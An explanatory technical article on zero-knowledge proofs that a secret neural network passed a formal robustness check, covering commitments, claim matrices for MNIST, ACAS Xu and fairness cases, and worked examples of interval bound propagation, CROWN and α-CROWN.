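# Zero-knowledge proofs that a hidden neural network passed a formal robustness check

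## What is proved, and what stays hidden

A zero-knowledge proof of robustness is a cryptographic proof that lets a neural network's owner convince an outsider that the network passed a formal check, while keeping its parameters secret. The check establishes that the network's answer stays the same for every input in a stated region. Such a check normally requires access to the whole network. Many owners will not allow that, because the network may be a trade secret and because anyone who holds a copy can look for ways to fool it or try to recover its training data. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first system that performs the check without disclosing the network, for tiny networks. Three more systems, PANDA, Azkaban and SecureCROWN, followed in 2026. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness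 Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureCROWN, which uses a joint computation by two parties instead of a zero-knowledge proof.

### Robustness as a claim about a region

A feed-forward network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant called its bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a very small example with one input x, a weight of 2, a bias of 1 and a ReLU. This network computes max(0, 2x + 1), so it turns 3 into 7 and −2 into 0.

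A whole layer computes max(0, Wh + b), where h is the vector of outputs from the previous layer, W is the matrix of weights and b is the vector of biases. The last layer of a classifier usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets W and b, which the owner wants to keep secret. The number of layers and their sizes make up the architecture.

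A trained network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still make an error when one of them is changed slightly. An input altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Albarghouthi describes, for instance, a stop sign that a car's vision system misses after minor vandalism.

Local robustness is the absence of adversarial examples near one particular input. Take a handwritten 7, stored as 784 grey pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a radius of 0.1. The region then contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.1. In general, let $x_0$ be the input, $c$ the class that the network predicts for it, and $\varepsilon$ the radius. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

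$$f_c(x) - f_t(x) \ge 0$$

for every rival class $t$ and every $x$ whose coordinates all lie within $\varepsilon$ of those of $x_0$, where $f_c$ and $f_t$ are the scores of the two classes. The difference on the left is the margin. Whether the prediction is correct is a separate matter: a network that calls every image a 7 is robust at every input and at any radius.

Testing cannot establish a claim of this form. Even if each pixel could only be 0.1 darker, unchanged, or 0.1 brighter, the region would contain 3^784 images, or roughly 10^374, and the real region contains infinitely many. Attack programs, which search for adversarial examples, find far more of them than random tests do, but an attack that finds none does not prove that none exist. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) groups attacks with testing as methods that cannot guarantee the absence of errors.

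### Why "not certified" does not mean "not robust"

A certifier is an algorithm that reads the weights and tries to prove the claim for the entire region at once. It must never accept a false claim, a property called certifier soundness. Ideally, it would also produce either a proof or a counterexample in every case.

Exact methods of that kind exist. Once a ReLU's input is known to be always positive or always negative, the ReLU behaves like a simple linear function, and if this holds for every ReLU, standard methods solve the rest quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2^n combinations of positive and negative. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, or about 10^90 combinations. Their solver proved several properties of the networks while checking only a tiny fraction of these combinations.

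No method is likely to be that lucky on every network, and Katz and colleagues gave the reason. They started from 3-SAT, a standard hard puzzle. The solver of the puzzle must set a number of variables to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause is a list of three conditions of which at least one must be met. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU is enough to compute

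1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 if none does. Add up the results for n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So an algorithm that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach a given value would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every problem in the large class called NP. Most computer scientists think that impossible.

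The original proof had a gap. Network inputs can be fractions, and setting every variable to ½ satisfies all the clauses. Katz and colleagues added an extra piece of network to rule out such inputs, but the published version failed to exclude them. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem is just as hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

Exact checking of such shallow networks stays hard even when the input region is small. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for any region that has an interior, which includes every box with a positive radius. Adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the worst-case hardness either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proved that, under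 a standard assumption about NP, no exact method can have a reasonable expected running time for every starting network, even after independent noise is added to every weight and bias. This theorem concerns the worst networks that an adversary could choose. It does not show that typical trained networks are hard to check, and the collision-avoidance results suggest that some are manageable.

Practical certifiers therefore remain sound but do not settle every case. They compute bounds on the output and accept a claim if the bounds are tight enough to prove it. These bounds can be loose. In another of Albarghouthi's toy networks, one unit computes −x and the next adds x to it, so the output is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, a simple certifier that tracks only ranges computes that x lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0]. It does not track that the two terms cancel, so it concludes only that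 their sum lies in [−1, 1] and cannot confirm the true claim that the output never exceeds 0.5.

A certifier of this type is incomplete. It can return two results, which Song and colleagues label "robust" and "unknown", but it never returns "not robust". CROWN, the certifier inside PANDA, is also incomplete. According to Zhong and colleagues, it can confirm many but not all true robustness claims, and it cannot reliably refute a false one.

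### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The certifier needs the weights, and the outsider must not see them. Cryptography bridges this with two tools.

A commitment is a short string that the owner computes from the weights and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the weights, a property cryptographers call hiding. The owner also cannot later find different weights that match the same string, which is called binding. Yadav and colleagues use binding to stop model swapping, in which a company secretly uses different models for different customers.

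A zero-knowledge proof is about secret data and a public test. The prover holds the data and wants to show that they pass the test; the checker examines the proof without seeing the data. Three properties define the tool:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover whose data pass the test can convince an honest checker.
- **Soundness:** a prover cannot convince an honest checker of something false, except with negligible probability, however far the prover strays from the rules.
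- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns that the data pass and nothing more about them, even if it is the checker who strays from the rules.

Here the secret data are the weights, and the test checks whether they match the published commitment and whether the certifier accepts them.

Although the outsider cares about robustness, the proof shows that a certifier accepted the network. The hardness results explain why. Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle handle any statement in NP, meaning any statement with short evidence that a computer can check quickly. A failure of robustness has such evidence, since a single misclassified input is enough. But nobody knows of short evidence that would work for every robust network, and most theorists doubt that any exists. When a practical certifier accepts a network, its finished run serves as the evidence. Robust networks that the certifier can't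 verify get no certificate.

Cryptography and neural network research use some of the same terms differently. The "verifier" is the checker in cryptography, but usually the certifier in the literature on neural networks. "Soundness" is more confusing because both of its meanings matter here. Certifier soundness means that the certifier never accepts a false claim about a network. Proof soundness means that a cheating prover cannot get a false statement past the checker. If the certifier is unsound, an honest prover can give a valid proof that the certifier accepted a network that is not robust. If the proof system is unsound, a dishonest prover can convince the checker of an acceptance that never happened. "Complete" also has two meanings, and PANDA combines a complete proof system with an incomplete certifier.

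### Arithmetic in a finite field

Proof systems of this kind add and multiply whole numbers modulo a large prime p instead of using ordinary computer arithmetic. Counting runs from 0 to p − 1 and then starts again at 0. When p is 7, for example, 5 + 4 is 2 and 5 × 3 is 1. In this system, called a finite field, one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by 0), and every result is exact.

The restriction comes from how the checker catches errors. The prover encodes long lists of secret numbers as polynomials, and the claim that a computation is correct becomes the claim that two polynomials are equal. Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points, so comparing them at one random point of a very large field is enough. With a degree of a million and a field of about 10^76 elements, a common size, a false equation passes with probability below 10^−70.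 Random masks hide the values that the comparison would otherwise expose. Floating-point arithmetic, which networks normally use, would break this check because it rounds at every step, so the two sides of a true equation can differ in the last digit.

Neural networks fit this arithmetic badly in two ways. First, their weights are fractions, so the prover has to multiply each one by a fixed scale and round it. With a scale of 1,000, a weight of 0.3718 becomes 372. Second, the result of a ReLU depends on whether a number is negative, but a finite field has no built-in order. Modulo 7, for example, −1 is the same as 6. The prover can't use a short chain of additions and multiplications to determine which of two elements is supposed to be larger, so every comparison requires extra proof steps. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) identifies both the loss of precision and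 the computational overhead of non-linear steps as weaknesses of existing zero-knowledge methods for AI.

### A hospital as prover

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the roles with a hospital that has trained a network to predict a patient's risk level from reported symptoms. Someone deciding whether to rely on the network wants to know that a typo or synonym in a patient's report will not change the prediction. The hospital cannot hand over the weights because they may reveal health information about the patients in the training data, which American privacy law protects.

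The hospital, as prover, first publishes a commitment to the weights. It then agrees with the prospective user, who acts as checker, on a public statement containing the symptom report as a list of numbers, the radius, the claim about the margins, and the network's architecture. A box around a list of numbers is at best a stand-in for typos and synonyms, and Albarghouthi warns that distances of this sort often make little sense for language. Cryptography cannot fix this weakness because it lies in the claim itself.

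Next the hospital runs the certifier on its own machines. If the certifier accepts, the hospital produces a proof that it holds weights that match the commitment and that the certifier accepts for this statement. The checker runs a short program that takes the commitment, the statement and the proof, and accepts or rejects. The hospital keeps the weights, the biases and all the intermediate values of the certifier's run private, but it reveals the architecture. Zhong and colleagues point out that an owner could disguise the network's exact dimensions by padding it with dummy layers and weights.

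If a proof is accepted, proof soundness implies that the certifier accepted the committed weights. Certifier soundness then implies that the committed network is robust throughout the box around that one report, provided that the scaled whole numbers faithfully represent the original weights. If the hospital never delivers a proof, the checker can conclude very little, because it cannot distinguish a network with an adversarial example inside the box from a robust network for which the certifier's limits were too loose.

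## Writing the claim and committing to the network

Before an owner can prove anything about a hidden network, the two sides need an exact claim. PANDA handles claims of one general form, which Zhong and colleagues write as

$$C\,f(x) \le u \quad \text{for every } x \text{ whose coordinates all lie within } \varepsilon \text{ of those of } x_0.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of output scores, $C$ is a matrix of fixed numbers with one column per output, and $u$ is a list of limits with one entry per row of $C$. Each row of $C$ gives a weighted sum of the scores, and the claim is that every such sum is at most its row's limit everywhere in the box.

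The public statement consists of $x_0$, $\varepsilon$, $C$, $u$, the architecture and the commitment to the weights. The owner can use one commitment for any number of certificates, so a checker can tell that they all concern the same network, though not that the owner actually uses it. The owner should commit before learning $x_0$ and $\varepsilon$, because otherwise they could train a network to behave well in that one box and then commit to it. Yadav and colleagues have the owner commit before any customer uses the model.

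### One rival class or nine

In the handwritten 7 example, the network has ten outputs, one for each digit from 0 to 9. If the only concern is that the 7 might be mistaken for a 1, then $C$ has a single row, with 1 in the column for the digit 1, −1 in the column for 7 and 0 everywhere else, and $u$ is 0. The claim becomes $f_1(x) - f_7(x) \le 0$, which means the score for 1 never exceeds the score for 7. In general, $C = e_t - e_c$ for a predicted class $c$ and a rival class $t$, where $e_i$ is a row with 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere.

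A certificate of this claim leaves open whether the network takes some image in the box for a 9. To exclude every other digit, the parties need nine rows, one for each rival:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}
1&0&0&0&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&1&0&0&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&1&0&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&0&1&0&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&1&0&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&1&0&-1&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&1&-1&0&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&-1&1&0\\
0&0&0&0&0&0&0&-1&0&1
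\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ \vdots \\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With zeros in $u$, another class's score may still tie with the 7's. A checker who wants a clear margin can ask for −0.5 in every entry instead, which requires the 7's score to be at least 0.5 higher than every other score throughout the box.

Zhong and colleagues define robustness against a single rival class. Their paper gives neither the radius nor the number of rivals for the certificates in its experiments. CROWN certified between 93 and 100 images on each of their networks for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. These counts are hard to interpret without the radius, because almost any network passes if the box is small enough.

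### An output bound on a collision-avoidance network

The same form covers claims that are not about a predicted class. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied are prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace using less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), the angle at which it appears, the intruder's heading, the intruder's speed, and the speed of the system's own aircraft. It then outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

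One property concerns an intruder that is far away and slow. If it is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. With that score in the first column, the claim is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad u = 1500.$$

The input region is also a box, once the parties add the highest distance and speed that the system handles. But its sides are very unequal. The angles can take any value in the full circle, while the speed of the system's own aircraft varies by only 55 feet per second. The statement therefore needs a separate radius for each coordinate instead of a single $\varepsilon$. The published version of PANDA uses one radius for all coordinates and was not tested on ACAS Xu. Extending it to separate radii looks easy,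 since CROWN uses only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.

The width of the input box is a bigger obstacle. Katz and colleagues' exact solver proved this property for 41 of the 45 networks, after about 1.5 million case splits in total, and timed out on the other four. An incomplete certifier would probably compute very loose bounds for such a large region. The usual remedy is to cut the box into smaller ones, as the software company MathWorks does in an example for another ACAS Xu property. In a zero-knowledge version, each smaller box would need its own proof. The checker could easily confirm that the boxes cover the whole region, because they are public.

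Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, and five of them fit $C f(x) \le u$. One of these requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaches from the left. It takes four rows of $C$, each subtracting a rival's score from that of "strong right". The signs are the reverse of those for the digits because the lowest score wins here.

The remaining five contain an "or". For example, when an intruder is straight ahead and closing in, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. So at least one of the other four scores must be lower, but which one can vary across the box. The rows of $C$ can only express "and", but the prover can still get a certificate by proving something stronger, such as that "strong left" scores lower than "clear of conflict" throughout the box. If that is false, the prover can split the box and name a different advisory for each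 piece.

### Fairness as robustness with some inputs left free

FairProof, a system by Yadav and colleagues, certifies what they call local individual fairness. This requires that two people who are similar in everything relevant get the same decision, whatever their gender, race or other sensitive features. In one of their datasets, the decision is about a loan, and the sensitive feature is whether the applicant is a foreign worker.

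This is a robustness claim with the same matrix $C$ but a different box. An applicant's ordinary features, such as income, may change by at most $\varepsilon$, while the sensitive ones may take any value. Sensitive features usually have only a few values, so Yadav and colleagues fix them to each combination, compute a radius for each and report the smallest. In the form $C f(x) \le u$, this gives one box per combination, so a yes/no feature gives two boxes, and adding a feature with three values gives six. $C$ must use the same class $c$ in every box. Otherwise a network that approved all citizens and rejected all foreign workers would pass, since its output would never change within a box.

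FairProof measures distance as the square root of the summed squared changes, so its region is a ball. A box with the same $\varepsilon$ contains that ball, and with 100 ordinary features its corners lie $10\varepsilon$ from the centre. A certificate for the box is therefore stronger.

Either kind covers a single applicant and only the features someone has listed as sensitive. If foreign workers tend to have different jobs, and the numbers for those jobs differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the network can still treat them worse.

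### What the statement gives away

An accepted PANDA certificate divides the information as follows.

| | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Region | the input $x_0$ and the radius $\varepsilon$ | – |
| Claim | $C$ and $u$ | the bound that the certifier actually computed |
| Network | number and sizes of the layers, activation function, commitment | weights and biases |
| Certifier's run | the fact that it accepted | all intermediate bounds |

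The architecture alone can be informative. Anyone who knows that a network's layer sizes are 784, 1,024, 1,024, 1,024 and 10 can work out that it has 2.9 million parameters and estimate how much memory and computation it needs.

A robustness certificate also reveals the network's prediction at $x_0$ and at every other point of the box. Zero knowledge does not hide this, because it is the fact that the owner is proving. One certificate reveals little, but an owner who issues thousands of them discloses part of how the network classifies its inputs.

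Some systems reveal more than the statement being proved. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and acts as a linear function within each. FairProof searches outward from the applicant's input across the boundaries between these regions, and its proofs reveal how many boundaries it examined. For simplicity, Zhong and colleagues built the PANDA prototype from versions of the cryptographic components that are not zero-knowledge, and they warn against using it to protect confidential weights.

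An owner who wants to hide the layer sizes can pad the network, as Zhong and colleagues suggest. An extra unit has no effect if all its outgoing weights are 0. An extra layer has no effect if it passes every value on unchanged, which works with ReLUs because their outputs are never negative. The checker then learns only upper limits on the true sizes. But padding adds computation. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of their width, so doubling the width of every layer multiplies the running time by about eight. Extra layers can also loosen the bounds, so the certifier may fail to prove a claim it could prove for the original network.

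Cryptographers have started to hide a network's architecture as well as its weights. In *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) let the prover commit to both and then prove that the committed architecture is valid. Their system is for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. On one such network, VGG16, the prover needed only 30% more time than with a leading system that hides the weights but reveals the architecture. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, by Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), the prover first proves each matrix operation, then proves that these proofs are valid without showing how the operations connect. *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that is faster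 for deep networks and scales to a billion parameters.

These three systems prove that a hidden network computed a given output. Running a certifier takes more computation, but this also consists largely of matrix products, so the same methods might work there too. PANDA would need a redesign, because its checker uses the public architecture to determine which proofs to expect.

### Wishes that nobody can write as inequalities

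Most certifiers read their claims in the VNN-LIB file format, the de facto standard according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The format can express only linear conditions on a single network. Even so, version 1.0 had no formal definition of its grammar or of what a claim means, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) points out that nobody could therefore prove that a tool handled claims correctly.

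A precise claim can still be the wrong one to check. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never be the worst-rated advice when an intruder is distant and slow, but their solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they tested for this. The behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property mistaken, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, which can outweigh everything else when the intruder is far away. For a different property, the solver found an input on which a network's output contradicted the original lookup table, a real fault that called for retraining.

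Distances and speeds are already numbers, but the requirement that a language model "does not help build a weapon" is harder to write in this form. Someone would have to describe the dangerous requests as a box, or as a manageable list of boxes. People can ask for the same help in other words, in another language, or through a series of innocent-looking questions, and these requests may be far apart when represented as numbers. Changing a single word can also make a dangerous request harmless.

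The output condition is no easier to write. A language model computes a score for each possible next piece of text, and a row of $C$ can require that one particular piece never outscores another at that point. But whether an answer helps someone build a weapon depends on the meaning of the whole text and on what the reader already knows and owns. Nobody knows how to express this as inequalities on the scores.

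One could train a second network as a judge that rates the danger of each answer from 0 to 1. The two networks together form one larger network, and "the rating never exceeds 0.5" is an inequality one could try to prove about it. But a proof would show only that the judge's ratings stay within that limit, and it would still hold if the judge gave a low rating to a dangerous recipe written as a poem. The parties would also still need to specify a box of inputs.

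Zhong and colleagues warn that people could think a certificate guarantees more than it formally does. The risk is greatest when the concern is about what inputs mean, because the certificate only covers inputs whose values fall within set numerical ranges.

### What to settle before the proof

The prover benefits from a small radius, so the prover should not choose it. The checker can choose it, or both sides can adopt an outside standard. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of grey, about 0.004 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With a radius of 0.003, the box would contain no other image that such a file can store, so the certificate would be worthless in practice. A sensible minimum is the sensor's normal error, or the largest change an attacker could make without anyone noticing.

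The parties also have to agree on units, because networks usually receive rescaled inputs. *Add ACAS XU property #1 in why3 syntax* (Alberti, 2021) gives the box for the distant, slow intruder in the network's units, where the distance runs from 0.6 to about 0.68 and each angle from −0.5 to 0.5. Comparing these limits with the physical ones shows that a radius of 0.01 corresponds to about 603 feet of distance, 3.6 degrees of angle, and 11 or 12 feet per second of speed.

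A difference of 603 feet hardly matters for an intruder 56,000 feet away. For one 400 feet away, the box would include aircraft at more than twice that distance, as well as impossible negative distances. A shift in angle has more effect at long range, where 3.6 degrees moves the distant intruder about 3,500 feet sideways, compared with less than 100 feet for one at 1,500 feet.

Published results do not always allow this conversion. Katz and colleagues also tested the robustness of one network at five points, and at one of them the largest safe radius was between 0.025 and 0.05. They did not state the units. The distance could be off by 1,500 feet or more without changing the advice if the radius is in the network's own units, but by less than an inch if it is in feet. A checker should therefore ask for a separate radius for each input, in physical units, and the public formula used for the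 conversion. The formula can disclose a little about the data. For example, FairProof's features are standardized, so its radius is in standard deviations, and an applicant has to learn how widely incomes vary in the dataset to convert it to money.

The limits in $u$ need the same care. CAISAR, a platform for checking neural networks, converts the network's output back to the original scale before comparing it with 1,500. A prover who compared the unconverted output with 1,500 would be proving a different claim, possibly a trivial one.

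Even the sign of the scores can differ between versions of the same network. In the version of the ACAS Xu benchmark that MathWorks documents, the scores have the opposite sign and the highest one wins, so the score for "clear of conflict" must be at least −1,500. The correct row for that version starts with −1. If the parties copied the row that starts with 1 and kept the limit of 1,500, they could get a valid certificate that the original score never falls below −1,500, which doesn't show that it stays under 1,500.

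## Computing the bounds that will be proved

Once the claim is fixed, the owner runs a certifier on the real, unencrypted weights. The choice of certifier determines which true claims can get a certificate and how much computation the proof must later cover. PANDA uses CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN is easiest to understand by comparison with interval bound propagation, a simpler method whose main weakness CROWN fixes.

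A network small enough to work through by hand shows the difference. It has two inputs and one hidden layer of two ReLUs, which receive the totals

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

Let $h_1 = \max(0, z_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, z_2)$. The predicted class scores $2h_1 + 1.5$ and its only rival scores $h_1 + h_2$, so the margin is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 1.5.$$

The input is $x_0 = (1, 0)$, where the margin is 1.5. The radius is 0.6, so $x_1$ ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and $x_2$ from −0.6 to 0.6.

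The network is robust in this box. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so $h_2$ can exceed $h_1$ by at most the distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$. That distance is $2|x_2|$, which is at most 1.2, so the margin is at least 0.3. It equals 0.3 when $x_2$ is −0.6 and $x_1$ is 0.6 or more. A certifier must derive a lower bound of at least 0 from the weights without an argument tailored to this network.

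### Interval bound propagation

This method replaces every number in the network with a range and computes the ranges layer by layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its midpoint μ and its half-width r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

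where |W| is W without its minus signs. For a ReLU, which never decreases, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of the range.

In the example, the inputs have midpoints 1 and 0 and half-widths of 0.6. Both $z_1$ and $z_2$ then have midpoint 1 and half-width 1.2, so both lie in [−0.2, 2.2]. After the ReLUs, both intervals become [0, 2.2]. The margin has midpoint 1.1 − 1.1 + 1.5 = 1.5 and half-width 1.1 + 1.1 = 2.2, so it lies in [−0.7, 3.7]. Because the lower bound is negative, the method fails to certify a true claim.

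Every range up to the last step was exact. The error comes from combining the ranges as if $h_1$ and $h_2$ varied independently, when both depend on the same two inputs. A margin of −0.7 would need $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = 2.2$ at the same input, but $h_2$ reaches 2.2 only at the corner (1.6, −0.6), where $h_1$ is 1.

Computing separate ranges for the two scores would have given a still worse result. The predicted class scores at least 1.5 and the rival at most 4.4, so the worst-case margin would be −2.9. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by merging the claim into the last layer, so that the shared $h_1$ cancels before they compute any range. CROWN does the same by multiplying the last layer's weights by the claim matrix $C$.

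Interval bound propagation is very cheap: it costs about as much as two ordinary predictions.

### Two lines around each ReLU

CROWN carries linear functions of the input, rather than ranges, through the network, so terms that cancel in the network can also cancel in the bound. Linear layers need no approximation, but for each ReLU, CROWN uses a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that bound the function from above and below over the range its input can take.

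Let that range be [l, u]. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is linear over the range, so both lines coincide with it and nothing is lost. Otherwise the range contains 0 in its interior and the ReLU is called unstable. The upper line is the chord between the function's values at the two ends:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l).$$

The lower line is $az$, where the slope $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set $a$ to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the function.

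Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 2.2. The upper line is $\tfrac{11}{12}z + \tfrac{11}{60}$ and the lower line is $z$. The area between the function and the lower line is 0.02 with this slope of 1, compared with 2.42 for a slope of 0. CROWN can also bound curved functions such as the sigmoid, but it then needs a small numerical search to find where a line should touch the curve.

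### The backward pass

CROWN works backwards from the output to the input. At each stage it has a valid bound of the form $y \ge A h + d$, where A is a matrix of coefficients and d is a constant. The first bound is the last layer itself, with A = (1, −1) and d = 1.5. Three operations then take the bound back through one layer.

CROWN splits A by sign into $A_+ + A_-$, here (1, 0) and (0, −1), because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. A lower bound on y therefore uses the lower line where the coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative.

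**Substitute the lines.** With $\underline{a}, \underline{b}$ for the slopes and intercepts of the lower lines and $\overline{a}, \overline{b}$ for those of the upper lines, the update is

$$d \leftarrow d + A_+\underline{b} + A_-\overline{b}, \qquad A \leftarrow A_+\,\text{diag}(\underline{a}) + A_-\,\text{diag}(\overline{a}),$$

where diag places a list of numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. In the example, A becomes (1, −11/12) and d becomes 1.5 − 11/60 = 79/60. The bound is now about $z_1$ and $z_2$ instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$.

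**Substitute the linear layer.** Since $z = Wx + b$, CROWN first adds $Ab$ to d and then replaces A by $AW$. The biases here are 0, and the product is (1 − 11/12, 1 + 11/12), so

$$y \ge \tfrac{1}{12}x_1 + \tfrac{23}{12}x_2 + \tfrac{79}{60}.$$

In a deeper network, the three operations repeat until the bound is about the input. What remains is to turn it into a number. A linear function has its minimum over a box at a corner, so CROWN takes the lowest value of each input with a positive coefficient and the highest value of each input with a negative one:

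$$L = A_+(x_0 - \varepsilon\mathbf{1}) + A_-(x_0 + \varepsilon\mathbf{1}) + d,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. This gives 0.4/12 − 23 × 0.6/12 + 79/60 = 0.2, and CROWN certifies the claim. PANDA's claims are upper limits, so it would compute the same result as −y ≤ −0.2, with the upper and lower lines exchanged.

CROWN improves on intervals because the $x_1$ terms nearly cancel. Its bound is still 0.1 below the true minimum because its lines only approximate the ReLUs. Its bound is lowest at the corner (0.4, −0.6), where the true margin is 0.5. There the lower line gives −0.2 for $h_1$ instead of 0, and the upper line gives 1.1 for $h_2$ instead of 1.

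The lines can also give looser bounds than ranges, or interval bounds. The range for $h_1$ shows that it is never negative, while CROWN's lower line allows −0.2. Such errors can outweigh the lines' advantages in networks trained specifically to have tight interval bounds. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for one such MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, interval bounds left 10.68% of the test images uncertified and CROWN left 65.26%.

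### Why the running time is O(m²n³)

CROWN needs the limits l and u of every ReLU before it can draw the lines. In the example, these limits came directly from the inputs. In a deeper network, CROWN treats each hidden layer in turn as the output and runs a backward pass from there, using the lines already drawn for earlier layers.

In a network with m layers of n units each, a pass from layer k requires k − 1 products of n × n matrices, and each product takes about n³ multiplications. All the layers together require 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2 products, so the running time is O(m²n³). Computing lower and upper limits separately only doubles the work.

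PANDA's largest test networks have 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 1,024 units. By this count, CROWN needs about 5.4 billion multiplications to bound one margin, while an ordinary prediction needs 2.9 million. CROWN is still fast, and Zhong and colleagues measured 0.44 seconds on one processor core for the ReLU version. An exact solver such as Reluplex can take hours to find the smallest harmful change for a network with just 300 ReLUs.

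Nearly all of this work goes into the hidden layers, because the last pass has only one row per rival class. A hybrid method called CROWN-IBP therefore uses intervals for the hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output, which cuts the running time to O(mn²) per rival class. It also gives 0.2 on the two-unit network, because the intervals for the hidden units are exact there.

This shortcut loosens the bounds more in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, replaced some of CROWN's hidden-layer bounds with interval bounds to split the computation between two graphics processors. With 256 units per layer and a radius of 0.02, the output bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer MNIST network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one. The bounds remained valid, but an error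 of 792 would far exceed any ordinary margin.

### α-CROWN: tuning the lower lines

CROWN chooses the lower slope by a rule of thumb, but any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore tune the slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. It computes the bound, calculates how a small change in each slope would affect it, adjusts the slopes to improve it, resets any that have left the range from 0 to 1, and repeats. Each round of tuning requires another full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) notes.

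Only one lower line matters in the example, the one under $h_1$. With slope $a$, the lower bound on the margin is

$$a - 0.7 \ \text{ for } a \le \tfrac{11}{12}, \qquad 0.4 - 0.2a \ \text{ for } a \ge \tfrac{11}{12}.$$

A slope of 0 gives a bound of −0.7, no better than interval arithmetic. CROWN sets the slope to 1 here, which gives 0.2. The best slope, 11/12, gives 13/60, or about 0.217.

The same calculation for other radii shows how far each method can go on this network:

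| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 0.6 | Largest radius it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | 0.375 |
| CROWN | 0.2 | 0.667 |
| α-CROWN | 0.217 | 0.683 |
| Exact answer | 0.3 | 0.75 |

In this example, the two lines are parallel at the best slope. SecureCROWN always uses parallel lines, so it would find 0.217 without tuning. The zonotopes in Azkaban's certifier also rely on parallel lines. This choice reduces computation too, because Song and colleagues' version uses one coefficient matrix for both the lower and upper bounds.

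On large networks, though, parallel lines usually do worse than CROWN's rule. The original CROWN experiments compared the two on networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and CROWN's rule increased the average certified radius by 19% to 26% over parallel lines. For one of these networks, the four-layer MNIST network that Zhong and colleagues later used for PANDA, CROWN's average radius was 0.00997 against a single randomly chosen rival class. If the pixels span a range of 1, as is usual, this is about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file and a tenth of the radius in the handwritten 7 example. This gives a rough idea of the radii behind PANDA's results.

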